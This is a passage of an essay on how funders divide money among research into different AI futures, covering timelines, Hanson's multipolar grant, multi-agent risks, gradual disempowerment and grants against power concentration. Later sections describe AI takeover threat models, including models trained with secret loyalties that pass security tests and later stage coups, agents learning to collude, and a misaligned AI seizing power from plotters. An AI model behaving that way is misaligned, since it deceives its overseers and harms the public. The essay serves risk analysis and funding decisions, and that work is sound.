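The S-shaped curve sometimes leads to different advice from the logarithm. Extra money achieves almost nothing at the bottom of the curve, so a funder who is far from ready may do better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part. Cook and Corlouer found a few cases in which a funder who expected AGI around 2030 should still save in case it came later. More often they found that such a funder should not save, and sometimes even a funder who expected AGI around 2050 should spend quickly, because influence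 would soon cost too much.

The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". One input, the $32 billion counted as available to effective altruist causes, was soon wrong. More than half of it was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which filed for bankruptcy 18 days after the paper came out. The paper had also used the $32 billion to estimate that the movement's money was growing by about 20% a year. Without his fortune, the same calculation gives roughly 7%. By the paper's own tests, slower growth and a smaller starting sum would both tend to lower the best spending rate, though slower growth alone still left it above what funders were spending.

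They thought the model's biggest weakness was that it mostly leaves out research that other people pay for. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, that research is the main reason to favour early AI. In another model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate is no more than 5% a year even if AGI is coming soon. So there is some agreement that spending should speed up when AGI looks closer, but not on how much.

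### Does early AI deserve extra money?

The argument for favouring early AI is that fewer people will have time to work on it. If AI comes in 2028, only people who are already studying the danger or about to start can help. If it comes in 2045, people will have nearly twenty more years to study it, and most of them haven't started yet. A funder can also postpone work on late AI, but it can't make up for missed work on early AI.

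Cotton-Barratt thought people might also neglect early AI for fear of embarrassment. Someone who gives it a 1% chance may be right to work on it, but 99 times out of 100 it won't happen and the work will probably look silly afterwards.

The fullest reply is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill. They compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They accept that the worlds where this happens early are more neglected, and that AI systems are more likely to seize control in them. But they argue that a funder can often achieve less in those worlds, because there is little time to found organisations or train researchers, and it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well. Later automation also gives money more time to grow. Forethought puts the effective altruism community's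 past growth at 10–25% a year, and at that rate resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035.

They also ask how good the future would be if AI didn't seize control, because preventing a takeover matters more if something good would follow. Each estimated the chances of avoiding several other failures, including extreme power concentration, wars and pandemics, and leaders with bad values, and multiplied those chances together. Taylor's results were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. MacAskill's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Both scored 2035 highest, about 30% above 2027 for Taylor and 50% for MacAskill. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as cutting it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

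Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers who can start immediately may well manage that, but they doubt funders can, and suggest that funders aim closer to 2035. For work on improving the future once people have avoided a takeover, they lean towards 2045. They describe some of their numbers as "illegible guesses" and say that on another day they might have put 2027 first. They also leave out how likely each date is, so a funder would still have to weight each date by its probability.

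Some useful work takes a long time. An AI safety community in China, a treaty, or the career of a politician who starts in state government might need a decade or more, and no amount of money in the last year would make up for a late start. These long lead times are the best answer to the claim that work on late AI can wait. Forethought accepts, though, that work aimed at early AI can produce researchers who are useful later.

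The possibility that AI arrives early may not be so neglected now, either. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that professionals working on AI's risks were already hedging strongly against it. In an interview that Robert Wiblin summarised the same year, Ord gave 2038 as his middle estimate for transformative AI but couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. He wanted governments to prepare for early AI while working on institutions and treaties that take many years to build.

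Coefficient Giving already spreads its AI work across different possible arrival dates for AI, and thinks most of it would be worth doing even if AI came late. This seems sensible for a large funder. The argument for focusing on early arrival is strongest for a project that can begin now with people who already know the subject. By the end of 2026, a new organisation would have only about a year to make a difference in Forethought's earliest scenario.

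### What is a forecast worth?

Before dividing its budget, a funder could pay for a forecast of which future will happen. The forecast is worth paying for only if some result would change a later decision, and its value is the expected improvement in that decision.

The funder with $5 million can afford only one $3 million study. It chose the second future, with a weight of 0.6, and has $2 million left. If a perfect forecaster told it which future was coming, it would always fund the right study, and the expected good would rise from 0.6 to 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 3, or 1.4. It could therefore spend the remaining $2 million on that forecast and still more than double the good it expected to do, provided that extra money would have added little to the study.

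A forecaster who could tell the funder only whether emulation was coming would raise the expected good to 0.9. But if a forecast could only move the probability of emulation from 10% to 5% or 15%, the funder would choose the second future either way, so even an accurate forecast would not help. The forecast would change the decision only if it raised the probability of emulation above about 18%.

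Cotton-Barratt applied the same test to AI in his slides. He said it is worth knowing whether AI will arrive in 5 years or 50, because people would do different work in each case. He considered separately when to try to change something, which makes sense if people can affect it, it matters to the outcome, and they know which direction is better. He thought the amount of well-directed safety work met those conditions but the date when AI arrives didn't.

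Cook (2022) later used the spending model in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* to estimate the value of better forecasts. The funder in this example is unsure whether the middle estimate for AGI should be 2027 or 2039. If it is almost certain of one date and then becomes almost certain of the other, changing its spending plan raises its chance of success by 20–40% in relative terms. Changing the plan after its confidence shifts by less than ten percentage points adds almost nothing. Better forecasts are therefore most valuable to funders who are confident and wrong, although their confidence gives them the least reason to commission one.

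A study can also be worth funding because of what someone else, such as a government, would do with it. The same test applies, but the funder has to guess how another organisation would react to each result, which is harder than predicting its own reaction.

### Guesses, overlaps and unpublished weights

Nobody knows the probabilities used in this arithmetic, and they do affect the split. If the chance of emulation in the first example were 20% instead of 10%, with five points taken from each of the other two futures, emulation's share of the budget would rise from $2.1 million to $3.8 million, the largest of the three. But a funder who had used 10% by mistake would lose only as much as if it had wasted 7% of its budget. With logarithmic returns, a moderately wrong split does little harm because every future still gets a reasonable amount, but leaving out a future altogether can do much more.

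The usefulness of studying a future is probably harder to estimate than the future's probability. People can check forecasts against events, but a funder may never find out how much a study would have helped.

Only one of the futures in the example could happen, but futures can also overlap. Early AI and a single dominant power, for instance, often go together. MacAskill put the chance that some country gains a decisive strategic advantage at 90% if AI research is automated by 2027 and at 60% if it takes until 2045. A funder with separate budgets for early AI and unipolar futures might pay twice to prepare for nearly the same world. It would do better to estimate the probability of each combination, though just two dates and two kinds of control give four combinations to estimate.

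A path-general study is useful in several futures. If its helpfulness is 1 in all three, its weight is also 1, because the probabilities add up to 1. That is higher than the best specialised study's weight of 0.6, even though the general study is no more helpful in any future than the weakest specialised one. General research also leaves less for specialised research to do. If existing general work already does as much good in each future as $6 million of specialised research would, the best split of the $10 million is $4 million, $6 million and nothing for emulation.

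There is little evidence that funders make calculations like these. Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula for balancing causes, and it hasn't published the weights it gives to different AI futures. Because staff time is its main limit, it should also compare how much good each grant does per hour of staff work. By that measure, a large grant to a familiar team could do better than a small one to a better but unfamiliar project.

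Outsiders can't easily work out the weights from the grants either, because a single grant may cover several futures. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggested looking at how much of the field's effort goes towards different arrival dates for AI, which would be a start.

Donors need to know what others have already funded. In the example where others had already spent $8 million on the first future and $1 million on the second, a new funder who didn't know this would split its $10 million in the original proportions and put $3.6 million into the future where it was least needed. It would do as much good as a well-informed funder with $8.1 million. In these examples, not knowing what others have funded reduces the good a funder does by more than twice as much as getting the probability of emulation wrong by half.

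## Why fund the study of futures with many powerful actors?

In early 2015 hardly anyone seems to have been funding research on multipolar futures. Robin Hanson had been writing *The Age of Em*, his book about one such future, without a grant. On 26 January he and AI Impacts held a workshop to find projects that other researchers could take up, which Grace planned as two or three hours in a private home in Berkeley.

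The Future of Life Institute was about to open its first grant competition. Two weeks later, Grace (2015) published the workshop's suggestions in *Multipolar research questions*, hoping they would help people who were thinking of applying.

AI Impacts listed 31 projects without ranking them, and marked 11 as concrete. One of the 11 was to collect what people know about ordinary software development, such as how far ahead the leading team usually is and how often the lead changes. If AI is like other software, those facts are evidence about whether one developer could get far ahead of the rest. Other projects were closer to open questions, such as whether giving each mind a vote would wreck a democracy if anyone could cheaply turn money into new minds. Another was whether people could keep their investments through what faster minds would experience as millions of years. AI Impacts suggested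 starting that one with data on past expropriations.

Another suggestion was to pick one multipolar scenario, such as brain emulation or AI much like today's software, and predict it in detail. Hanson was already covering brain emulation, and AI much like today's software became the subject of his next proposal.

### Hanson's proposal

Hanson wrote the proposal for the Future of Life Institute in May 2015, and the text is preserved in George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary*. It is one of the few documents in this field that explicitly categorizes futures. Hanson separated unipolar from multipolar scenarios, then distinguished three kinds of AI that might reach human level first: brain emulations, a steady accumulation of software tools, or a breakthrough in how to design a mind.

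He proposed to study a future in which human-level AI comes mainly from programmers adding more and more software, at costs like those of existing software, and no single actor dominates making or using it. This scenario is both multipolar and path-specific. He argued that a safeguard that works in every future is desirable but may be expensive, so it helps to know more about the particular future a safeguard has to work in.

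Hanson planned to spend the first of three years collecting models of what software costs to write, test and adapt, and of how much programmers' productivity varies. In the second, he would use those models to describe nearly human-level AI and work out its social consequences. He would spend the third on talks and publications, and said he might write a book. He expected to say more about the transition to this kind of AI than he had about the transition to emulations. Software that falls short of human ability is already useful, so its spread should be easier to forecast than the arrival of emulations, which would be abrupt because half an emulation is worth very little.

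None of the Future of Life Institute's six grants for research on AI futures went to him. Open Philanthropy funded the project a year later. The proposal still ended by warning that if the institute didn't pay for this analysis, probably nobody would for a while.

The original budget was $264,525 for May 2016 to May 2019. It covered 3.75 months of Hanson's time each year (less than a year in total), a research assistant at about $30,000 a year, a computer and some travel. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy added $12,910 because the university had raised what it charged to release him from teaching, which brought the grant to $277,435. That's about $92,000 a year. In its later call on AI governance, Open Philanthropy usually wanted a first grant to be at least twice that size.

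### Why Open Philanthropy paid for it

Open Philanthropy's staff wanted more careful analysis of AI scenarios in general, and didn't necessarily think Hanson's was the most likely one. They expected his data to be useful even to people who assumed a different future, and hoped other researchers would apply his method to other scenarios.

The funders also thought Hanson was well suited to the work. They found his book *The Age of Em* thoughtful, though they didn't agree with all of it, and he had a plan ready before they showed any interest.

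In April 2016, two months before Open Philanthropy gave him a grant, Hanson told the funder why he doubted that one AI could improve within days or weeks and gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Open Philanthropy (2016) wrote that it thought a few insights might let an AI learn very quickly how to get better at many things, while Hanson thought intelligence was too complicated for that. Open Philanthropy then paid him to work out a future in which he was right, which is a good use of money for a funder that isn't sure which view is correct.

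The claim that nobody else would pay is probably true. Hanson told the Future of Life Institute that no patron had deliberately funded his work on emulations, and he wrote in *AI As Software Grant* that he had never before had support for his work on the future. It's less clear whether the research depended on the money. He had tenure, so he was free to choose his own subjects, and he had just finished a long book of the same kind on his own time. He said he could do the new project without funding but would more likely turn to something else. Open Philanthropy accepted this with little evidence besides his word.

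It worried most that it might later conclude that the scenario had been foreseeably very unlikely, for instance because advanced AI turned out to be very different from other software. It decided that having many scenarios analysed was worth that risk.

Hanson took the same worry seriously. When he announced the grant, he challenged readers to say, in terms an engineer or economist would understand, how future AI software would differ from the previous seventy years of software. He hoped to extend his models to fit the most common answers. Several replies discussed neural networks. One reader pointed out that engineers train these on huge collections of data instead of specifying their behaviour, which makes them hard to test. Another expected the cost of the training data to change the economics. These replies, from 2016, described how developers now build the leading AI systems. Modern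 AI still contains a lot of conventional software, but its core didn't accumulate package by package. The path Hanson assumed therefore looks doubtful today, though his assumption that no one actor would dominate has held up better so far.

### What the grant produced

The book doesn't seem to have appeared. Hanson's official George Mason University biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, listed two books in March 2026. *The Age of Em* came out in June 2016, the month of the award. *The Elephant in the Brain*, about hidden motives in everyday life, came out in January 2018, in the middle of the grant. A 2016 reply on Hanson's blog, apparently his own, said that this second book was already written and under review, so it wasn't a product of the grant either.

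Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether Hanson had found an assistant, how far he had got with the book, and whether the results seemed useful. As of July 2025, its public page on the grant still listed these questions without answers.

The most likely product is a study of automation. In September 2019, four months after the budget period ended, Hanson told AI Impacts that he had spent the last few years on data about how automated American jobs are. *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) used 1,505 expert reports on 832 kinds of job from 1999 to 2019. Hanson reported in *Automation* that 25 ordinary features of a job, such as whether a machine sets the pace of work, explained over half the variation in how automated jobs were. Those features predicted automation equally well at the start and end of the period, and jobs that became more automated didn't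 on average lose pay or workers. He acknowledged that the experts' standards might have drifted, which could have hidden a large rise in automation.

This fits part of the plan, because a slow takeover of the economy by software ought to be visible in such data. The study appeared in *Economics Letters*, and in 2025 Hanson wrote in *No Recent Automation Revolution* that another five years of data hadn't changed the results much. But neither his two posts about the study nor the 2019 interview mentions the grant, so its connection to the study is a guess based on the dates and the subject. The study also doesn't describe a multipolar future.

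Hanson also wrote about the underlying dispute in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (February 2019). He discussed a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler to treat advanced AI as many separate services, often from different firms, each with a task too narrow to give it any reason to take over the world. He would quite possibly have written the post anyway.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and that preparing for it was like asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war. He thought a hundred researchers would be plenty. He wanted more people to explore futures that had nothing to do with AI, with effort roughly in proportion to each scenario's probability and some extra for extreme consequences. The probabilities have to come first, he said, because nobody can judge how extreme a scenario is before exploring it.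 This rule is simpler than weighting each future by how much research would help, but it would leave little for a neglected, unlikely future. The best argument against relying on it is his own forecast. AI has advanced much faster than he expected, so a funder who had adopted his probabilities in 2019 would have spent far too little on AI.

Open Philanthropy expects many of its grants to achieve little, and this one was cheap, so it would be unfair to call it a failure just because it produced no book. The missing report is harder to excuse, because the grant was partly meant to give other people a model to copy. A short account of what Hanson tried and where he got stuck would have done that even if the project went badly.

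### When every agent does its job

Hanson studied many-actor futures as an economist, asking what sort of society would result. More recently, researchers have studied how AI systems could harm people through their interactions with one another, even if each system would pass a safety test alone.

The broadest survey is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation by Lewis Hammond, Alan Chan and colleagues. They divide failures among AI agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome worse for all of them than a deal they could have made. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete.

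Suppose two companies send AI agents to divide $100 of profit from a joint project. Each agent calculates that it will get more by irrevocably committing to accept no less than $60. Either commitment would have worked if the other agent had stayed flexible, but because both commit, neither company gets anything. Neither agent disobeyed its owner or made an error that testing it alone would reveal. The problem gets worse if AI agents are better than people at making irrevocable commitments.

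Collusion has a precedent in much simpler software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations that had apparently adopted pricing algorithms. Where two stations shared a local market, profit margins rose if both adopted the software but not if only one did. The economists had to infer adoption from how prices moved, but the pattern is what one would expect if the programs had learned that undercutting a rival is unprofitable, which they could have done without being told to fix prices.

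The main objection to funding this work is that businesses will do the useful parts anyway. Companies lose money when their agents can't work with other people's, so they have a strong incentive to fix the problem, and more capable agents should be better at finding deals.

The objection seems mostly right for miscoordination, because an agent that keeps colliding with other agents is a bad product. The objection is much weaker for collusion, because both companies gain from the high prices and the people who lose aren't party to the arrangement. Conflict is somewhere in between. Firms would like to avoid failed negotiations, but each would also like its own agent to make the threat and get its way. A philanthropist who accepts this reasoning should leave miscoordination to industry and fund work on collusion and conflict.

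A second difficulty is that the research can backfire. The skills that let agents cooperate, such as predicting each other and making credible promises, also help them collude or make threats. Knowing how to teach agents to cooperate without making them better at collusion and threats would be valuable, but how to do so is still an open research question.

### Losing influence without a takeover

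In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever seizes it.

One argument for funding this work starts with why institutions serve people at all. Voting and consumer choice are part of the reason, but governments also need taxpayers and soldiers, firms need workers and customers, and a culture needs people to make it and pass it on. An institution that neglects the people it relies on tends to suffer for it. If AI can do the work, fight, and produce the books and films, that pressure weakens. The institution may keep the same laws and elections for years while having less and less reason to take notice of the public.

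A state that collects most of its revenue from a few AI companies, rather than from taxes on wages, can ignore a strike without losing much revenue. Similarly, rulers of countries that depend on oil revenue often give citizens less say because they don't need their taxes. Effects in one area can also spread to others. Companies that no longer depend on workers can lobby for rules that favor automated firms, and those rules speed up automation. A company that keeps its human managers, or a country that keeps its human officers, risks losing to a rival that replaces them.

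Competition drives this problem, so it arises mostly in futures with many powerful actors. A single ruler with no rivals could choose to keep people involved, even if that were less efficient. The problem also goes further than the future Trammell and Patel describe, in which the owners of capital end up with almost everything, because Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even the owners would stay in charge for long if machines made all the decisions about their property.

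The obvious reply is that people would notice. If AI systems do what their users want, then users can ask them where things are heading and how to stop it, and voters would still have the legal power to act on the answer. On this view, the underlying danger is the familiar one that AI systems won't follow instructions, and solving that would solve this problem too. Kulveit and colleagues answer that good advice doesn't remove the competition. Every firm may know that all of them would do better by keeping people in charge, and each may still find that it would lose too much by going first. That is a fair answer, but it makes the argument depend on how badly people coordinate, and governments do sometimes hold back an entire industry.

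Hanson had made a different objection in the 2019 interview, before anyone used the phrase. He said that no generation has ever controlled the ones that followed and that human values have already changed enormously, so people who fear that the future will drift from their values should have worried even without AI. He didn't think it made a fundamental difference whether our descendants were human. Many readers will disagree, and the comparison won't reassure them much. He also disputed that smarter agents are harder to control. Economists have studied for decades what happens when an owner relies on an agent with its own interests, and he said they haven't found that the problem grows with the agent's intelligence. But those economists studied human agents, who were never much smarter than their employers.

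Much of this came up at the 2015 workshop, ten years before these ideas had long reports of their own. AI Impacts' list of risks distinctive to multipolar futures included competition leading to an outcome nobody wanted at the start. It also had separate projects on human owners of capital and on whether AI agents would make stronger commitments than people do.

### Who pays for it now

The Cooperative AI Foundation is the most specialised funder. It began with a commitment of $15 million from Macroscopic, so the two count as separate funders only up to a point. In July 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation described these recent grants:

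| Recipient | Grant | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| New York University | $150,974 | AI agents that adapt quickly to unfamiliar partners |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | How AI models might pick up goals such as spite |
| Uppsala University | 639,830 SEK | Measuring how well AI systems can coerce others |
| Harvard University | $213,707 | AI help for negotiators in humanitarian crises |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 373,000 SEK | Risks to international security from interacting AI agents |

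The grants total about $570,000 at the exchange rates of the time, or roughly twice the Hanson grant. The foundation had made four more grants that it hadn't yet published, and said it would soon announce another chance to apply.

The New York project will test its agents in Welfare Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy that rewards players for looking after their own populations. The agents have to form stable coalitions with players they don't know, without being exploited. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to know whether a model that has read many examples of spiteful behaviour is more likely to become spiteful in later training. If so, developers could choose training data that favours cooperation. The Uppsala grant directly addresses the danger of backfiring, since some abilities that help parties cooperate, such as making commitments credible, also make coercion possible.

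All five study a mechanism or a narrow problem, and none tries to describe a whole society, as Hanson meant to. That probably makes them easier to judge, since a reviewer can check whether an agent formed a coalition. The results may also be useful in more than one future, because even a single dominant firm could run thousands of agents that have to cooperate. But somebody still has to combine the results into a description of a whole society, and grants of this size and kind won't pay for that.

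If Macroscopic spent even a tenth of its expected $100 million for 2026 on cooperation between AI systems, that would be more than 17 times the value of the five grants in the table.

The Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit that Drexler helped to found in 1986, openly favours multipolar futures. It argued in 2025 that most scenarios in which powerful AI arrives soon end with one centre of control, either because a government and the leading companies join forces or because an AI escapes everyone's control. The institute thinks people haven't sufficiently examined their beliefs that such scenarios are likelier and safer than the alternatives. One authority in charge of everything is also a single point of failure. The institute says researchers have underexplored multipolar futures, but it doesn't insist that such futures would be better or are more probable. It has also published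 multipolar scenarios under the name AI Pathways.

Most of the institute's money goes into building things. Its grants for secure AI and for AI based on neuroscience come to $3–5 million a year, and it wants open-source projects that can grow quickly. One model is seL4, the core of an operating system, which gives each program access only to what it needs for its task, so an attacker who breaks into one part can't easily reach the rest. The institute would like institutions to follow the same principle. It is also interested in personal AI agents that find and negotiate deals for their owners, so that large groups can cooperate without a central broker.

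Another $1 million funds a prize for rough, cheap brain emulations made from recordings of behaviour and brain activity instead of a complete map of the brain. So a version of the future in *The Age of Em* does have a funder, although the institute wants to create emulations, while Hanson only wanted to know what would happen if somebody did.

### Does one actor win in the end?

Some people think multipolar futures are hardly worth studying because they won't last. Whoever has the best AI can use it to build a better one, so a small lead might grow until nobody can catch up. A government could also take over its country's AI companies and merge them. MacAskill's estimates imply a serious possibility that one country will gain a decisive lead, even if AI research isn't fully automated until 2045.

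One reason, according to Hanson, is that predictions of concentrated power have failed before. Marx and Engels expected each industry to fall to a monopolist and the monopolists to merge into a few giants that would run everything. People have also often expected war to leave one empire ruling the world. In Hanson's view, a lasting lead requires innovation to come in large jumps, and it rarely does. He told AI Impacts that the most-cited papers in every academic field receive only a small share of all citations, and that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. Even AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was reportedly on trend when its computing power is taken into account.

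The opposing argument depends on self-improvement, and none of those examples could improve itself, so they can't settle the dispute. The evidence since 2019 is mixed. Progress has been much faster than Hanson thought possible, but several companies have made similar advances at nearly the same time.

A funder who expects one winner still has some reason to pay for this research. Before anyone wins, there will be several contenders, and what they do then, including signing treaties and racing each other, may decide who wins and on what terms. Expecting one winner does weaken the case for a study like Hanson's, which follows a multipolar society through and beyond the transition, but it hardly changes the case for work on conflict between AI agents.

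### Are many actors more dangerous?

Others accept that a multipolar future could last but think it would be worse. If powerful AI makes it easy to build a terrible weapon, each additional actor with access raises the chance that someone will use it. Nick Bostrom made a general version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), suggesting that humanity might survive some technologies only with very strong policing and global governance.

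Having several advanced AI systems instead of one could raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Suppose each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe. With five independent systems, the chance that at least one is unsafe rises to 67%, but at least one is almost certain to be safe. Five systems are therefore much worse than one if a single bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe, but much better if a good system, with people's help, can hold off a bad one. Which is true depends on whether attack or defence is easier. The benefit also depends on the systems being independent. Developers who use the same methods and similar data may all make the same mistake, in which case five systems offer little more protection than one.

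This danger is a reason for funders to spend more on research, since a study does the most good when there is harm to prevent. It's a stronger objection to the Foresight Institute's programme, which could make a multipolar future more likely as well as safer. The institute acknowledges that its projects bring new risks and wants tests for them. In 2015 AI Impacts described it as a common view that a multipolar future would be better in the long run than rule by one hostile AI, and proposed research to inform the comparison. But few people would prefer rule by a hostile AI, so it's harder to compare a multipolar future with one dominant power that has good intentions, or claims to have them.

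## Why fund the study of futures where one group or system takes control?

The dominant power in a unipolar future could be an AI system that nobody can control, or a small group of people whose AI does exactly what they tell it. Almost everyone else would lose their say in either case, but research that helps prevent one may not help prevent the other. For years funders paid mostly for work on uncontrolled AI. Since 2024 several have also paid for work on the risk that people will use AI to seize power.

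### Uncontrolled AI and uncontrolled people

In an AI takeover, an AI system pursues goals its developers never intended, and people can't correct it or switch it off. The usual remedies are technical, such as better training and ways to detect a model that is hiding something. In extreme power concentration, a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else, and the AI may work perfectly. Better training could make this worse, because an AI that obeys every order from the person in charge is what an aspiring dictator needs. The defences against this are mostly rules about who can give the AI orders and who can see those orders.

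Funders knew about both dangers from the start. Open Philanthropy mentioned "intentional misuse or catastrophic accidents" when it explained its contribution to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition. But most of the early money went to preventing accidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Grantmaking work* lists only two rounds of safety grants and a set of technical safety fellowships as AI programmes before 2024. The 2015 grant for Nick Bostrom's centre paid for some research on who might end up in control, but the institute had no programme devoted to people seizing power through AI until 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had its Freedom Track by 2025, and Longview Philanthropy opened a funding call in 2026.

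This added a second concern without replacing the first. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research offered about $40 million, ten times as much as the Future of Life Institute's programme on power concentration.

The change probably has a lot to do with how capable AI has become. In 2015, no AI system would have been much help in taking over a country.

### How a small group could do it

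The best-known account of the problem is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). Anyone who wants to overthrow a government today needs a lot of help. Soldiers have to occupy the buildings, and officials have to keep the country running afterwards. Any of them can refuse, resign or call a journalist. If AI can do their jobs, the plotters no longer need them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen:

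- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone. By the time he gives an illegal order, there is nobody left to refuse it.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside an AI company trains a model to serve him while it appears to serve its customers. Military robots that run on this model pass their security tests, go into service, and carry out a coup when he wants one.
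- **Exclusive access.** A few people at an AI company or in government keep the best models to themselves. They use them to design weapons, break into computers, plan and persuade, until they are strong enough to take over.

They want AI companies to forbid their models from helping with coups, audit those models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to set rules for their own use of AI and to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. For example, one corrupt executive couldn't control all of an army's drones if they ran on models from three companies.

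These rules would be difficult to introduce because they are supposed to restrain the company leaders and ministers who would have to adopt them. Those people have more reason to agree early, while none of them knows who would be in a position to attempt a coup. That is also a reason to fund the research before the danger is obvious.

In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter gave a reason why funders who worry only about AI takeover should also care about people using AI to stage coups. The plotters have to trust the AI with enormous power, and they can't easily have other humans watching it. A misaligned system might then take the power for itself. If this is right, preventing coup attempts also prevents some AI takeovers. But the commenter conceded that if the AI handed power back to the plotters, that would be a sign that alignment was working.

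### Thirteen grants against power concentration

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million for projects to reduce AI-driven power concentration. Its call for proposals, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, uses "power" broadly, to include wealth, political authority, and control of what people read and watch. It covers takeover by a group, such as a government with total surveillance or a company stronger than elected governments, and takeover by uncontrolled AI that leaves no human in charge. The institute warned applicants against projects that would transfer power to AI systems, even if the power were spread among many systems.

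It was also sceptical of the simplest remedy, giving everyone the models. Large technology companies became very powerful even though most of their core products have open-source alternatives, and the companies with the most resources often gain most from open software. The institute was more interested in AI under public control, assistants loyal to their users, and ways to share income when labour has lost its value.

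Outside experts reviewed proposals of up to eight pages, and 13 won grants. The projects varied a lot:

- The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* would investigate how AI developers gain influence in politics, the media and the military. CalMatters and The Markup, two news organisations, would track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions.
- The Institute for Security and Technology would work out when American competition authorities should take national security into account in cases about AI companies.
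- Mila, a research institute in Montreal, would simulate online discussions to test defences against AI that manipulates them.
- One team would build an index of how far AI helps to concentrate power under each type of government, including mature democracies. Another would review surveillance laws and map the most likely ways for power to become concentrated.
- Formation Research would estimate the probability of different kinds of "lock-in", where a power structure becomes fixed for a very long time.

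The institute expected to give each project between $100,000 and $500,000. It published the actual amounts in short notices, including *Peace Research and Education Program* (2025), for a grant of $350,000, and *Institute for Security and Technology*, for $242,981. The grants in two other notices, *OpenMined Foundation* (2025) and *Formation Research* (2025), were well outside the expected range.

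OpenMined received $1,661,750, more than two-fifths of the institute's maximum planned spending. It is building a prototype that would let news organisations, research institutes and other data owners keep their data on their own computers while AI companies send queries and pay for each answer. This could strengthen the owners' bargaining position, which matters if power comes from controlling data, but it wouldn't do much to stop a general from seizing power with robot soldiers that obey every order.

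Formation Research got $80,300, about a twentieth as much, to produce a forecasting model, a set of detailed threats, some ways to counter them and a test of AI systems. This project is the closest of those above to the study of AI futures, and its budget looks small for the amount of work. The institute said its initial goal was to find out who was working on the problem and how, and to fund promising projects. Funding a varied round is a reasonable way to do that, but the institute spent much more on one piece of software than on finding out which threats are most likely.

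The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, received money to run its own further call for research proposals. Openly released models spread power, but anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards with a little extra training. The centre wanted research on safeguards that survive such training. If they worked, developers could give more people access to powerful AI with less risk of misuse. That would help prevent a unipolar future and make a multipolar one safer.

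### What Longview asked for

Longview's call was narrower and offered more money per grant. A Longview programme officer wrote in *New RFP on extreme power concentration* that such concentration may be one of the most important and neglected problems the world faces. Applications closed on 2 July 2026.

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* describes three mechanisms similar to those in *AI-Enabled Coups*. In the first, which Longview calls "coalition substitution and institutional capture", leaders automate the jobs of people who might have objected. The others are exclusive access to the most advanced AI, and models with a singular loyalty, open or secret, to one person or group. If governments and markets relied on a secretly loyal model, it could make millions of small decisions in its owner's favour without needing to stage a coup.

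Longview also explains why such a regime could last. Dictatorships end when the dictator dies, foreigners invade or the public rebels. Sufficiently advanced AI could keep pursuing the founders' aims after their deaths and have enough economic and military strength to defeat everyone else. Longview thinks hard-to-reverse steps towards such a regime could plausibly happen within five years.

It listed twelve priority areas, in no particular order:

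| Area | An example of the work |
|---|---|
| Foundational research | Work out how a power grab could happen and which defences matter most |
| Situation monitoring | Watch for secret agreements between governments and AI companies |
| AI integrity and secret loyalties | Detect tampering with a model or its training data |
| Frontier company policies | Draft limits on what AI companies will provide to governments |
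| Law-following AI | Decide when a model should refuse an order that looks lawful |
| Oversight of AI in government | Make agencies keep records of what their AI agents do |
| Autonomous weapons | Design chains of command that don't put one person in charge of everything |
| Mass surveillance | Draft laws on how governments may use AI to watch their own citizens |
| Political economy | Model a state that lives off AI revenue and no longer needs its taxpayers |
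| AI tools for citizens | Build research assistants for judges, journalists and legislators' staff |
| Compute in democracies | Study how the location of computing power affects who can dominate |
| Field-building | Run training programmes, conferences and workshops |

Longview wants several allied democracies to share computing power, so that no one country holds it all, and to stay well ahead of authoritarian rivals. If it achieved both aims, control would be spread among the allies, but together they would dominate everyone else.

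A typical grant would start at $100,000 to $2 million a year and last 6 to 18 months, so the whole sum could be anything from $50,000 to $3 million. Longview offered separate funding, usually for about three months, to people who wanted to move into the field. It said it would judge proposals for grants on five things:

1. **Theory of change.** Is there a believable account of how the work would make extreme power concentration less likely or less severe, or help people understand it?
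2. **Track record.** Has the applicant done something comparable, or shown promise?
3. **Strategic judgement.** Can the applicant make good decisions on a sensitive subject that changes every few months?
4. **Project risks.** Does the applicant know how the work could backfire, including by making an AI takeover more likely?
5. **Cost-effectiveness.** Is the expected impact large enough for the budget?

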